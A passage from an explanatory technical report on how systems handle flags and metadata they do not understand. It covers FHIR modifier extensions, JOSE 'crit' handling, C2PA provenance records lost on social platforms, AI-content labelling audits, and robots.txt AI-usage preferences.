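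HL7 allows five responses to a modifier. A program can apply it, reject the record, show the record's human-readable text without processing the data, ask a person to check, or carry on and attach a warning to its output. The last option still fails open, but with a warning, which the IPv6 bits do not provide. Showing the text is safe because HL7 requires it to reflect every modifier. The anti-prescription's text opens with a note that this is an instruction not to take the medication.

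A receiver can sometimes refuse just part of a record, because a modifier affects only the element that contains it and that element's children. In another of the guide's examples, a blood pressure record has a valid upper reading of 142 and a lower reading of 88 that a modifier marks as unreliable. The receiver can store the 142 and leave out the 88.

Rules of this kind can confuse implementers. In SourceForge's *Inconsistent use of @MustUnderstand* (2020), a ticket about a family of medical-device standards, developers asked what a receiver should do when an outer element and an element inside it have different flags. One participant's reading was that if the receiver does not know a flagged outer element, it drops both elements, but if it does not know a flagged inner element, it drops only that one. The developers closed the ticket as "wont-fix" three years later, after participants had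 pointed to existing rules that addressed the question.

FHIR now has its own field for negative orders. Grieve (2018), an editor of the standard, complained in *Modifier Extension Example* that the specification had made its own example obsolete for the third time. In HL7's *Resource MedicationRequest*, `doNotPerform` is an optional true-or-false field, where true means that the patient should stop taking the drug or not start it. The documentation marks it as a field that modifies the meaning of others.

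That mark appears only in the documentation, so a program written before the field existed receives `"doNotPerform": true` with no sign that it is more important than any other unknown field. On the implementers' forum, Ernebjerg (2019) asked in *mustSupport semantics and support for allowed fields* what a program should do with data it does not support. Another developer replied that an application should ignore unknown input and never fail on it. An old program built on that advice would read the negative order as a prescription, unless the two systems had first agreed on a version of FHIR. Turning a modifier into a standard field makes it easier for new software to support but removes the warning for old software.

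Hiller (2003) had proposed a rule to the W3C that would catch this case. Receivers would reject unknown elements from the standard's own vocabulary and ignore unknown elements that companies had added. But an old program would also reject every harmless field that a new version of the standard added.

Even up-to-date software has to check the `doNotPerform` field. A sample record in HL7's *Example MedicationRequest* for heparin, a drug that prevents blood clots, has the status "completed", the intent "order" and `doNotPerform` set to true. A hospital report that read only the status, intent and drug would count this order not to give heparin as a completed heparin order. HL7's *QI-Core Implementation Guide* (2018) therefore tells programs that look for negative orders to check both the status and `doNotPerform`.

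Some implementers were not sure what the field was for. In *MedicationRequest.doNotPerform*, Jokhani (2021), who was reviewing the record type for a UK version of FHIR, asked why anyone would issue an order for a drug that the patient should not take. Others gave the example of a chart instruction not to use ACE inhibitors, a type of blood pressure drug, meant to stop a colleague from prescribing one out of routine. One participant doubted that such a record would necessarily affect later orders for the drug.

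### When the flag disappears with its element

Each of these flags is attached to the element it protects or is part of that element's name. If an intermediary removes the element, the flag goes too, and the receiver gets a valid message with nothing to refuse. In the oxycodone example, the third program writes a database entry without the modifier. Every program that later reads the database can follow the rules and still get the wrong answer.

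Signatures reveal such a removal in certificates and in JOSE tokens, where `crit` has to be in the signed part of the header. PNG has no such protection by default. Each chunk has its own checksum, so a file remains valid after somebody deletes an ancillary chunk. In SOAP, an intermediary that ignores an unflagged block aimed at it even has to delete the block before forwarding the message, unless the sender has set another attribute, `relay`.

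Under FHIR, an intermediary program that changes a record should remove any ordinary extensions it does not understand from the changed part, because the change may have made them false. It must not change a record or element that contains a modifier extension it does not understand. Servers that only move whole records unaltered do not have to check for modifiers. If every intermediary follows these rules, a modifier stays intact until it reaches a program that uses the data.

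### Senders who leave the flag off

Flags that cause refusals are unpopular with the people who have to set them. HL7 itself advises implementers to avoid modifier extensions where possible, because other systems often cannot process records that contain them.

A large certificate authority (CA) can authorise a smaller one, such as a university's, and use an extension called name constraints to limit it to issuing certificates for addresses ending in `example.edu`. In return, the smaller CA gets lighter supervision and auditing. A device that ignores the constraint will let the university's CA vouch for any website. RFC 5280 therefore requires CAs to mark the extension critical. But the rules of the CA/Browser Forum, an association of CAs and browser makers, make an explicit exception. The clause *CA Certificate Name Constraints* says that CAs should mark the extension critical but need not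 do so where older applications do not support it.

Forum members argued about the exception in 2020. Dimitris Zacharopoulos of HARICA, a CA that uses name constraints for several smaller CAs, reported that over the years it had seen open-source software that would break if the extension were critical. Some customers already complained that people with old devices could not reach their sites. The major browsers enforced the constraint whether or not it was marked critical, so Zacharopoulos asked what the web would gain from making the mark compulsory. Another member, Tadahiko Ito, said some small connected devices might not be able to handle the change or receive updates.

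Sleevi, who worked at Google, took the other side in *Critical Name Constraints* (2020), arguing that any system that ignores name constraints has a critical vulnerability, because the lighter supervision depends on them. If the mark breaks such a system, it is working as intended, because it is meant to make insecure systems fail closed. Sleevi regretted that the forum had ever allowed the non-critical form, which at one time had potentially exposed users of Apple software.

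Zacharopoulos had a point about the major browsers, since marking a constraint critical adds nothing in software that already enforces it. The forum also permits the non-critical form, which keeps sites reachable in other software but silently leaves users without a protection that the auditing rules rely on.

The HTTP Extension Framework, published in 2000 as RFC 2774, let a web client mark an extension as mandatory. The client put `M-` in front of the request's method, so that `GET` became `M-GET`, and named the extension in a `Man` header. A server that supported the framework but not the extension returned the error code 510. A server that did not support the framework also refused the request, because it did not recognise `M-GET`.

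In theory, this solved the problem of old receivers, because even a server that predated the flag would refuse the request. But mandatory requests would therefore fail on almost every server at the time. Developers hardly used the framework, and the Internet Engineering Task Force later reclassified it as historic. Some newer agent protocols have the two sides declare required extensions before any work begins, which avoids the failed request but needs an extra exchange.

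### Receivers that skip the flag

A receiver can also ignore the flag itself. In March 2026, OSV's *PyJWT accepts unknown `crit` header extensions* disclosed that PyJWT, a Python library for JOSE tokens, never checked the `crit` list. The library accepted the test token that requires a second login factor, although it did not support the `x-custom-policy` extension. The advisory rates the flaw 7.5 out of 10 (high). NVD's *CVE-2026-32597 Detail*, the official US record, lists every version before 2.12.0 as affected.

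Other libraries had the same flaw. OSV's *Authlib* describes a 2025 case in another Python library, and Corgea's *fast-jwt accepts unknown `crit` header extensions (RFC 7515 violation)* describes one in a JavaScript library. The Authlib advisory also warns of "split-brain verification". If a company runs services in several programming languages, the services with strict libraries may reject a token that the others accept. The advisory's example of a critical field is `cnf`, which ties a token to a key that the rightful user holds. A service that ignores `cnf` could accept a stolen token from someone without the key.

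Libraries can keep such a flaw for years, probably because tokens with a `crit` field are rare. A library that ignores the field still handles everyday tokens correctly, so no user complains, as Saltzer and Schroeder would have predicted. Some protocol designers recommend regularly using made-up values at other extension points, and doing the same with `crit` would expose the flaw early.

The `crit` rule still helped. PyJWT broke a written requirement, unlike the browsers that skip `ALLOW-FROM`, so somebody had grounds to report it, and the maintainers fixed it. Even when receivers ignore a must-understand rule, the rule makes the silent loss a bug that a simple test can find.

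IPv6 has weakened its refusal flag for options meant for every router along a packet's path. Examining these options slows a router down, and attackers can use them to overload the part of the router that manages it. In 2017, Deering and Hinden discouraged new options of this kind because routers might ignore the whole group, drop the packet or put it in a slow queue, whatever the option's top two bits were. Under RFC 9673, published in October 2024, a router that cannot process such an option, or is not configured to, should act as if the bits were 00 and skip it. It may discard the packet only if its operator has configured it to, and it no longer has to send an error. Designers of new options for routers should set the bits to 00. The change does not affect options that only the packet's destination reads.

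### When refusal is worth its cost

Whether a receiver should refuse depends on how likely harm is and on what each kind of mistake costs. Let p be the probability that ignoring the constraint does harm, L the loss if it does, and C the cost of refusing when ignoring it would have been harmless. Going ahead has an expected cost of pL. Refusing has an expected cost of (1 − p)C. Refusal is the cheaper choice when pL > (1 − p)C, which gives

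p > C / (C + L).

With C = 10 and L = 1000, the threshold is 10/1010, or about 1%. Suppose a receiver refuses 100 such messages and only one of them would have done harm. The 99 needless refusals lose a total of 990, while the other refusal avoids a loss of 1000, so refusing is still slightly better. If the two values are swapped, as they might be for a heating system in winter, the threshold is about 99%, and the receiver should nearly always carry on.

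A receiver that does not understand a constraint has little basis for estimating p or L. The author knows what the constraint is for, so can judge them better, and the flag conveys that judgement in a single bit. But the author usually does not know C, because it depends on what the receiver is doing. SOAP leaves the decision entirely to the author, while FHIR leaves part of it to the receiver, which can reject the record, ask a person or issue a warning.

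The formula also applies only when whoever decides bears both C and L. Often the receiver bears C while somebody else bears most of L. If the receiver bears only a share s of the loss, its own threshold is C / (C + sL). With the same figures and a 1% share, that is 10/(10 + 10), or 50%. A self-interested receiver will then ignore a constraint unless harm is more likely than not, even though refusing is better overall once the probability of harm passes 1%.

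The cases above fit this pattern. A router's operator has to deal with the slower traffic, while the packet's sender relies on the option. A CA hears from customers whose sites stop working on old devices, but not from users whose devices silently accepted a certificate they should have rejected. Sleevi's alternative to the critical mark would have moved some of the burden back to CAs. If they did not want constraints that software can enforce, the forum could drop the special status for constrained CAs and require them all to undergo the full audit.

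Systems can also limit the disruption that refusal causes. An old web cache that obeys `no-store` only has to fetch the page again. The draft second version of HL7's *Understanding FHIR Modifier Extensions* recommends quarantining a record that has an unknown modifier, sending it to a person for review, and reprocessing it once somebody has added the modifier to a register. This delays the record but does not lose it. The draft also recommends tracking how many records from each source are quarantined, so that an operator can see the effect of refusing them.

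## Provenance records removed from images and video

A must-understand flag protects a rule only if the rule is still in the message when it arrives, and provenance records are often missing from images and video by then. A provenance record describes where a file came from and how people or programs changed it. It forbids nothing by itself, but it makes the file harder to misrepresent. For example, a video with an intact record of AI generation is hard to present as real footage, and a platform that has promised to label AI content can use the record to identify it.

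The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose steering committee includes Adobe, the BBC, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its records are publicly called Content Credentials. Wersényi and Koech (2026), in *Content Credentials*, describe the approach as shifting the burden of proof from the viewer to the producer. Detection software has to keep catching up with new ways of making fakes, so C2PA instead gives honest producers a way to document their work.

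### How a Content Credential works

C2PA's *Content Credentials*, the technical specification, uses a photograph as its example. The camera builds the record in five steps.

1. It writes several assertions, which are separate statements about the photograph, such as details of the camera and a small preview image.
2. It computes a hash of the photograph and stores that as another assertion. C2PA calls this a hard binding, because it ties the record to one exact file.
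3. It lists the assertions in a claim.
4. It signs the claim with a private key, and a certificate identifies the signer.
5. It packs the assertions, the claim and the signature into a manifest and embeds the manifest in the image file.

To check the photograph later, a program verifies the signature, recomputes the hash and compares it with the stored hash. Editing software that supports the standard adds its own manifest, which refers to the earlier one, so the file builds up a history.

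For AI-generated media, the most important entry is the digital source type. The International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), a standards body for the news industry, maintains the list of possible values. The value `trainedAlgorithmicMedia` means a trained model produced the content.

The manifest sits inside the file it describes, so the hash has to leave out the manifest's own bytes. In an example from C2PA, the hash skips 4,213 bytes starting at byte 9,960 and covers the rest of the file. Because the hash covers bytes and not the visible picture, the check can fail even when the picture looks identical, for example after a program packs the same pixels into a smaller file.

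A JPEG stores the manifest in APP11 segments, a type of block for extra data. Each holds at most 64 kilobytes, so a longer manifest fills several in a row. A PNG stores it in the `caBX` chunk, which C2PA specifies as "not safe to copy", so an editor that does not recognise the chunk must drop it after changing the image. W3C's *Safe to copy bit clarity* points out that ordinary image editors usually discard all chunks they do not recognise, even those marked safe to copy.

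If the editor kept the chunk, a checker would find a valid signature with a hash that no longer matched, and would report that the file had changed since signing. When the editor drops the chunk, the checker finds an ordinary PNG and gives no warning. The rule exists to stop programs from passing on outdated data, but here it also removes the data that would have revealed the change.

MP4 video posed the opposite problem. An MP4 file consists of boxes, much as a PNG consists of chunks, and Chromium-based browsers stop playback if the file has an unknown box at the top level. C2PA's designers therefore put the manifest in an existing general-purpose box type, `uuid`, instead of defining a new one.

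A checker may also receive a manifest that uses a version of the standard it does not support. C2PA allows the checker either to process the manifest as if the unfamiliar part were absent, which is the must-ignore rule again, or to report the whole manifest as having unknown provenance.

A valid record identifies the signer and shows that nobody has changed the file since it was signed, but, as IPTC's *Frequently Asked Questions on C2PA Content Credentials* (2026) explains, it does not establish that the content is true. Some analysts doubt even those assurances. Rubin Lake's consultancy review, *Digital Provenance*, cites a formal analysis, *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, which found that the current specifications fail their claimed security goals. The review also cites a RAND commentary, *Overpromising on Digital Provenance and Security*, as a warning against overstating what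 these systems can do for security.

### Where the record disappears

Most software that handles pictures on the web makes new files instead of passing on the old ones. A publishing system decodes a photograph into pixels, shrinks it for phones and desktops, and encodes each version as a new file. Unless a developer has written code to copy the manifest, the new files do not contain it, even if the system never detected it. A content delivery network (CDN), which keeps copies of a site's files on servers close to its readers, may then compress the images again, and it can also lose a manifest without detecting it.

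| What happens to the file | What remains of the record | What a checker finds |
|---|---|---|
| A CDN re-encodes the image but copies the metadata. | The whole manifest | A valid signature and a hash that does not match |
| A publishing system makes a smaller version without metadata. | Nothing | No record |
| A user takes a screenshot. | Nothing | No record |
| LinkedIn reads the manifest and puts a "cr" badge on the post. | The badge, on LinkedIn only | No record in the image that LinkedIn displays |

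Screenshots lose the record because Content Credentials belong to the digital file, not to the visual information in it, according to the Office of Research Integrity's *Forensic Tools for Content Provenance*. LinkedIn's badge is more helpful, but if somebody saves the picture from LinkedIn and posts it elsewhere, the posted file has no record.

IPTC advises publishers to configure their publishing systems and CDNs to keep the metadata, and to sign every size of every image. These steps protect a file only until it leaves the publisher's systems. Under C2PA, each program that later changes the file should write a new manifest that refers to the old one. To do this, the program needs a signing certificate and code that supports the standard, which are demanding requirements for software made to shrink images.

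Few provenance records currently reach readers. IPTC's *C2PA content credentials*, a page of its monitoring service Metawatch, reports that 15 of 6,845 images (0.22%) sampled from websites by July 2026 had a manifest. Four of the 15 were on IPTC's own site. Thirteen manifests were valid, and one had an expired certificate. The other had a good signature, but its hash no longer matched the image, which IPTC says typically happens when a CDN re-encodes the file.

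Most of the other images probably never had a manifest, so the 0.22% does not measure how often manifests are removed. But a browser that warned users about every image without a manifest would warn them about nearly every image on the web.

### Tests on social media platforms

For The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025), reporters generated a video with Sora, OpenAI's video app. They confirmed that the file contained a provenance record with the phrases "Created using Generative AI" and "Issued by OpenAI", then posted the clip to eight platforms with the default settings. All eight removed the record. Only YouTube labeled the video, in a description that users had to click to see, and the label read "Altered or synthetic content" without mentioning AI.

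One clip is not enough to estimate how often labelling fails. The removal result is more convincing because it was the same on all eight platforms, which suggests that their normal processing removes such records. Some of the companies had committed to the standard. Google, Meta and Microsoft, which owns LinkedIn, sit on the steering committee of the coalition that develops it, and TikTok and LinkedIn said in 2024 that they would use it to label AI-generated video.

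Indicator, an online publication about digital deception, tested how often platforms label AI-generated content. For an audit published in October 2025, its staff published 516 posts with AI-generated images and videos on five platforms over three weeks. The platforms labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Pinterest labelled the highest share of images, at 55%. Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own AI tools. TikTok labelled only the AI videos made with the tool in its own app.

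Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* reports a second audit, from March 2026. The audit covered the same five platforms and used more than 200 images and videos made with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI.

| Platform | Share of AI content labelled |
|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% |
| Pinterest | 67% |
| YouTube | about 50% |
| TikTok | about a third |
| Instagram | 15 of 105 images (14%) |

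Every platform except Instagram had improved since October. The two audits used different files, so the exact size of the improvement is uncertain. The result also depended on the device Indicator uploaded from, so a viewer cannot conclude much from a missing label, even on a platform that usually adds one.

A platform can read a provenance record without showing a label. Andy Parsons, who works on content authenticity at Adobe, told Indicator that many platforms read C2PA data but sometimes use it only internally. Of the six stages of a constraint, such a platform has completed parsing and understanding, but nobody outside the company learns of it. To a viewer, it looks the same as a platform that never checked.

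### The same mark in two places

IPTC used the March results to work out why labels were missing. All three companies use the same vocabulary for the digital source type, but OpenAI and Google store the value in a C2PA manifest, while Meta stores it as an unsigned tag in the ordinary photo metadata that IPTC defined long before C2PA existed. The platforms also differ in where they look for the value.

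| Tool and location of the mark | Instagram | LinkedIn | Pinterest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta AI: plain IPTC tag | Reads it | Misses it | Reads it |
| OpenAI: simple C2PA manifest | Misses it | Reads it | Reads it |
| Google: more complex C2PA manifest | Misses it | Reads it | Misses it |

IPTC inferred Instagram's column from the results. Instagram recognised only some of Meta's images. The LinkedIn and Pinterest columns help to explain those platforms' scores. LinkedIn labelled everything from Google and OpenAI but nothing from Meta, whereas Pinterest missed Google's content. If each tool made about a third of the test files, each platform would label two-thirds of them, which matches the 67% that Indicator measured. A user who relied on both would still see unlabelled images from Meta on LinkedIn and from Google on Pinterest.

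Google and OpenAI use different versions of the C2PA specification, and Pinterest fails to label Google's files because its software does not analyse the more complex assertions that Google writes. A post can appear without a label even if the record arrives with its signature intact. LinkedIn reads both versions, so the obstacle is not fundamental.

IPTC recommends that AI tools write the mark in both places. This would help on Instagram without any change to its software. The plain tag is weaker, though, because anyone with a metadata editor can delete or alter it without leaving a trace. Writing both gives an honest intermediary two chances to find the mark but does little to stop someone who wants to hide it.

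Experts disagree about whether the companies are unable or unwilling to implement C2PA. Brendan Quinn, IPTC's managing director, told Indicator that the platforms have the talent to implement it "tomorrow" and need only the will to prioritise it. Claire Leibowicz of the Partnership on AI, a non-profit, said in Indicator's first audit that there might be real technical obstacles, and asked companies to name them so that others could help. Pinterest's trouble with Google's manifests is consistent with her view. Technical obstacles are a less likely explanation when Google or Meta fails to label the output of its own tools, since the company controls both the program that writes the mark and the one that should read it.

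### Privacy reasons for removing metadata

Platforms also remove metadata on purpose. The Office of Research Integrity says they do this to save bandwidth and protect privacy. A photograph's metadata can include exactly where and when it was taken, and a person who posts a picture of their child at home may not know that the file contains their address.

IPTC, which promotes the C2PA standard, describes C2PA metadata as "removable by design". Many tools remove metadata from files for legitimate reasons, and IPTC argues that forcing the record to persist could harm compatibility and take control away from users.

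In *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI*, Masnick (2026) retells a scenario that worries the human rights group WITNESS. A documentary filmmaker records evidence of corporate wrongdoing and wants to pass it anonymously to investigative reporters. Her distributors require software that supports C2PA, and she entered her name, email address and country when she installed it. She has not used AI, but the provenance data in her footage could identify her.

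A platform could protect such people by deleting the sensitive details and keeping the mark of AI generation. This is easy with plain metadata, but deleting one assertion from a signed manifest would make the check fail, so C2PA defines a redaction procedure. A program removes the assertion and records the removal in a new claim. Anyone who checks the file can then see that something is missing, which they could not see if the whole manifest had been removed.

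IPTC reports that tools do not yet support redacting parts of a provenance record well. World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* notes that, according to C2PA's own documentation, redacted information may still be accessible in some cases. For now, IPTC recommends that news publishers strip the entire record before publication and sign a new one containing only what they will vouch for. This protects a source, but readers can no longer trace the file back to the camera and have to trust the publisher instead.

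### What a missing record shows

A file may lack a provenance record because the camera or AI tool never wrote one, a platform removed it, the owner removed it to protect somebody, or a forger deleted it. C2PA also permits the signer to keep the manifest in an external repository instead of in the file. A program that looks only at the file cannot distinguish these cases.

A short calculation shows how little the absence reveals. Let p be the probability that an image is AI-generated before anyone checks it, s the share of AI images that start with a record, and k the share of those records that survive. Assume that no real photograph has a record of AI generation. Then

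P(AI-generated | no record) = p(1 − sk) / (1 − psk).

Suppose half of all images are AI-generated and 90% of those were given a record saying so. If only 10% of records survive, the absence of a record lowers the probability that an image is AI-generated from 50% to about 48%, which makes it nearly useless as evidence. If 90% survive, it lowers the probability to about 16%. A missing record is therefore informative only when accidental removal is rare. Even then, the average survival rate would be misleading in the cases that matter most, because people who want to deceive others will delete the records from their own images.

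On a platform that labels some AI content, viewers may take an unlabelled fake for a real picture. If provenance records from cameras become common, viewers may also assume that a real picture is fake because it has no record. IPTC hopes that missing C2PA metadata will one day be enough to suggest that content might not be trustworthy. World Privacy Forum sees this as a risk, since missing metadata can count against content whose makers did nothing wrong. The people harmed would include those with older cameras and those who removed the record for their own safety.

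A checker can avoid both mistakes by reporting its uncertainty. The Decoder's *Microsoft's research argues AI media authentication doesn't work reliably* describes a Microsoft decision procedure for files with missing or flawed signals. Depending on what is left, the result is "low confidence", "lowest confidence" or no determination. Microsoft's own summary, *Media Authenticity Methods in Practice*, calls for research on tools that show people which signals are stronger and which are weaker where they see the content. Reporting uncertainty would make the failure visible to users, although they would have to get used to seeing "unknown" on most pictures.

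### Recovery by watermark or fingerprint

If the provenance record cannot stay attached to the file, something in the picture itself can point back to it. C2PA calls this a soft binding. It can be an invisible watermark, which is a pattern hidden in the pixels that encodes an identifier, or a fingerprint, which is a summary of how the picture looks. Unlike a hash, a fingerprint changes little when somebody resizes the picture.

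1. The signer stores a copy of the manifest in an online repository.
2. The signer hides an identifier in the pixels or registers the picture's fingerprint.
3. A platform removes the manifest from the file.
4. A checker reads the identifier, or computes the fingerprint again, and looks it up in the repository.
5. The repository returns the manifest, ideally with a small preview of the original for comparison.

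IPTC says that soft bindings can survive cropping, colour changes, rotation and screenshots. However, the recovered manifest contains the hash of the original file, which the altered copy no longer matches, so the checker has to rely on a statistical match. It can miss a watermark or detect one that isn't there.

Most vendors keep their watermarking methods private because anyone who knows how a watermark works can learn to remove it. This has led to many separate systems, and C2PA requires a checker to query every registered one. IPTC describes a possible shortcut, in which an open watermark identifies the private system to query, but this is not yet part of the specification. The repositories are also expensive to maintain.

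IPTC warns that because Adobe has published its TrustMark watermark openly, the watermark can prevent only accidental loss of provenance records, not deliberate removal. That is enough for honest intermediaries, such as a platform that re-encodes every upload. The platform has no interest in defeating TrustMark, and a checker could still find the record afterwards.

Some watermarks identify content as AI-generated without requiring a lookup. Google adds both its SynthID watermark and C2PA metadata to Gemini's images, and OpenAI has adopted the same combination.

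Users need a detector that covers the tool that made the file. OpenAI offers a public one that reports C2PA metadata, a SynthID watermark or "no supported signal", but it covers only content from OpenAI's tools. Someone who uploads a fake from another company's model gets "no supported signal" and could easily take that to mean the file is authentic. In August 2026, Indicator looked for detectors from thirteen companies, found six, and fooled five of them.

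A file's provenance record can also contradict its watermark. Nemecek, He and colleagues (2026), in *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking*, demonstrated files with a valid C2PA manifest asserting human authorship and an AI generator's watermark in the pixels. Both checks pass because each is run independently of the other. A platform that runs only one gets a clear answer and misses the conflict, so a careful checker has to run both and report any disagreement.

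Even a correct record can mislead if a platform simplifies it. The Decoder describes an attack in which someone makes a tiny AI edit to a real photograph, and the software correctly signs the result as modified with AI. A platform whose only label is "AI-generated" then applies that label and discredits a genuine picture. The platform has read the record but dropped the information that AI only modified the photograph.

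Using a watermark to recover a stored manifest can also restore details that a user or platform deleted to protect somebody. The filmmaker in WITNESS's scenario would be no safer if she stripped the metadata from her footage but left in a watermark that led to her name. A repository could preserve the label without exposing her by storing only the digital source type.

### Laws on marking, display and removal

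Lawmakers have begun to regulate different points in this chain. California passed its AI Transparency Act in 2024 and extended it to platforms with AB 853 in October 2025. The EU's rules are in Article 50 of its AI Act, and China's are in labelling measures that its internet regulator issued with three other agencies.

| | AI providers | Platforms | Removing the mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Since 2 August 2026, providers with over a million monthly users must embed their name, the system and its version, the time and a unique identifier in images, video and audio. | From 1 January 2027, platforms with over two million monthly users must detect standard provenance data, tell users about it and let them inspect it. | From the same date, these platforms may not knowingly strip such data, as far as this is technically feasible. |
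| EU, Article 50 | Since 2 August 2026, providers must mark synthetic output in a machine-readable way that makes it detectable. | No duty to read or display the marks. Those who use AI to make deepfakes must disclose it. | No ban. |
| China | Since 1 September 2025, providers must put a mark in the file's metadata and, for many kinds of content, add a visible label. | Since the same date, platforms must check the metadata and add a visible label. | Nobody may maliciously delete, alter, forge or conceal a mark. |

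The EU has given AI systems already on the market some extra months to comply. A voluntary code of practice advises providers on how to meet the marking duty, and according to IPTC it recommends combining a watermark with C2PA metadata. Article 50 requires marks to be robust as far as is technically feasible, which makes the AI provider responsible for ensuring that they survive a platform's processing. A platform that strips metadata from every upload does not breach the article.

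China's measures come closest to dealing with a missing record. Platforms must label content as AI-generated if its metadata contain a mark, and as possibly AI-generated if there is no mark but the uploader declares that AI made it. If there is neither a mark nor a declaration but the platform detects signs of AI generation, it must label the content as suspected. It must also write its own name and the content's status into the file's metadata, so that the next platform can read them.

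The bans on removal mainly address deliberate acts, but an image library may discard a chunk simply because it does not recognise it. A small CDN also falls outside California's definition of a large platform. California's duty to detect provenance data may therefore achieve more than its ban on stripping, because a platform can meet the duty only with software that can read the records. The law refers to widely adopted specifications from an established standards body but does not specify a version, so a platform that reads OpenAI's manifests but misses Google's might argue that it has complied.

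## Usage policies and model cards that do not follow copies

C2PA normally stores its provenance record inside the file it describes, so the record is lost only if a program drops it. The rules on how AI may use a web page, or on what people may do with an AI model, are usually in a separate file, so copying only the page or the model leaves them behind without anyone deleting them.

### Preferences in robots.txt

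Crawlers are programs that fetch web pages in bulk. Since 1994, website owners have used a file named `robots.txt` to list which crawlers may fetch which pages. A `User-agent` line names a crawler, and the `Allow` and `Disallow` lines below it list paths. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) made the format a standard, RFC 9309, in 2022.

The file controls only whether a crawler may fetch a page, so an owner cannot use these lines to let a crawler index a page for search but stop it from training a model on that page. According to *terms.txt* (2026), more than a third of classified crawler requests come from bots that serve several purposes, so a rule meant to stop training can also remove a site from search results.

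A parser reads the file line by line, takes the word before the colon and looks it up in its list of known lines. RFC 9309 requires crawlers to use the lines they can parse and leaves them free to skip others, which amounts to the must-ignore rule. Cloudflare, a company that delivers and protects websites, relies on this for its Content Signals, which add preferences about use. Cloudflare's *robots.txt setting* shows the lines it adds for customers who turn the feature on:

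```
User-Agent: *
Content-signal: search=yes, ai-train=no, use=reference
Allow: /
```

A crawler that supports the second line may index the site but not train a model on it. An older crawler skips that line and reads the third, which lets it fetch everything. Site owners may see a hint of this in Google's Search Console, which sometimes reports "Syntax not understood" for the new line. Cloudflare has seen no effect on crawling or search ranking, but that doesn't show that any crawler honoured the preference.

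As a fallback, the same file names eight AI crawlers, including GPTBot and ClaudeBot, and gives each the older directive `Disallow: /`, which any working parser understands. Only crawlers that are not on the list and do not support the signal therefore miss the restriction. The explanation of the signals, including the statement that visitors accept them as a condition of access, is in comments, which parsers skip by design.

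The IETF is working on a common vocabulary. The draft of 19 August 2026, *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, 2026), defines two labels, `train-ai` and `search`, each with the value `y` or `n`. The recipient of a statement determines from it whether each use is allowed, disallowed or unknown.

| | Unrecognised label | No preference given |
|---|---|---|
| Plain `robots.txt` | The parser may skip the line. | The crawler may fetch the page. |
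| Content Signals | The policy text has no rule for this. | The owner "neither grants nor restricts" permission. |
| IETF draft | The recipient must ignore it. | The preference is unknown, and the recipient chooses a default. |

The draft also treats mistakes as unknown preferences instead of errors. If an owner writes `search="n"` with quotation marks, the preference for search is unknown. If any label contains a capital letter, the whole statement fails to parse and every preference in it is unknown. A recipient that trains on everything not expressly disallowed would then treat a typing error as permission, and the owner would not find out. However, if several statements about the same page conflict, the most restrictive one applies, so an owner who states a preference in two places is better protected against losing one of the statements.

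Later versions may attach conditions to a preference as parameters, and today's recipients must ignore any parameter they do not know. A current recipient would therefore treat a hypothetical `train-ai=y;noncommercial` as unconditional permission to train. If the same rule were written as `train-ai=n;except=noncommercial`, also hypothetical, the recipient would treat it as a refusal, which is stricter than the owner intended. Anyone who adds such conditions to the format will have to choose between these two forms.

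Cloudflare and the IETF draft use different vocabularies. Cloudflare writes `ai-train=no` where the draft has `train-ai=n`, so a program built for one recognises neither the label nor the value used by the other. Cloudflare also has a signal, `ai-input`, for feeding pages to a model that answers questions. The draft has no label for this use, and its search category excludes AI summaries.

The IETF's work is behind schedule. The working group's page, *AI Preferences (aipref)*, listed the vocabulary and a companion draft on attaching preferences to web pages as due to become proposed standards in August 2026, but the companion draft had expired by late July. The August vocabulary draft still carries a notice that its contents do not reflect consensus. According to the group's March minutes (IETF, 2026), it had removed many contentious terms from the vocabulary and made little progress between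 meetings. Few publishers use Cloudflare's version. IPTC's *robots.txt — Content-Signal* found it on 21 of 502 news sites (4.2%).

### Rules that crawlers skip and rules they disregard

PPC Land (2026) reports measurements by TollBit, a company that sells bot monitoring and content licensing. In the first half of 2026, about 15% of the AI page fetchers that TollBit identified in Europe reached addresses that the site had disallowed. `Disallow` is one of the oldest lines in the robots.txt format, so these fetchers could probably parse it. Either the fetcher never requested the file, or its operator had it ignore the rule.

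*Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (Kim, Bock and colleagues, 2025) helps somewhat to distinguish bots that never read the rules from bots that disregard them. The study recorded visits by 130 self-declared bots to 36 websites over 40 days. It also tested three increasingly strict versions of `robots.txt` on one busy site, for two weeks each. AI search crawlers rarely requested the file, so its rules could rarely have affected them. Compliance fell as the rules became stricter, but this is limited evidence of deliberate disregard, because a bot that never reads the file will also break more rules when there are more to break. Some violations came from impostors using the name of a well-behaved bot.

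None of this evidence measures how many crawlers support the newer signals. *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (2026) counts Content-Signal lines on startups' websites but does not test whether any system reads them. Publishers may also be unable to tell a crawler that disobeys `Disallow` from one that skips `ai-train=no` because it does not recognize the signal, though a better parser would fix only the second problem.

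### Why no program reads a model card

A model card is a document that describes a model to its potential users. Mitchell and colleagues proposed the format in 2019. A card can list the model's intended and out-of-scope uses, its training data and its limitations. For example, the card for a model that summarises medical papers might list research as an intended use and diagnosis as out of scope.

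On Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models, the model card is the repository's `README.md` file. It begins with a short header of structured fields, such as `license` and `base_model`, which names the model that this one derives from. The rest is ordinary text.

A copied model runs perfectly well without its model card, but it usually fails to load without its configuration file, `config.json`, so people who make copies learn to include that file. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues, 2026) describes how Hugging Face's Transformers library first reads `config.json`, which contains facts such as the number of layers and the vocabulary size. The library uses these facts to build an empty network, then fills in the weights, the numbers that the model learned in training.

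Moving the restrictions into `config.json` would help keep them with copies of the model, but would not enforce them. A loader can check that a layer has the right size, but it cannot check compliance with a ban on diagnosis because it has no information about whether the calling program will summarise papers or advise patients. Someone who knows the application's purpose has to read the rule.

### One banned use, from base model to application

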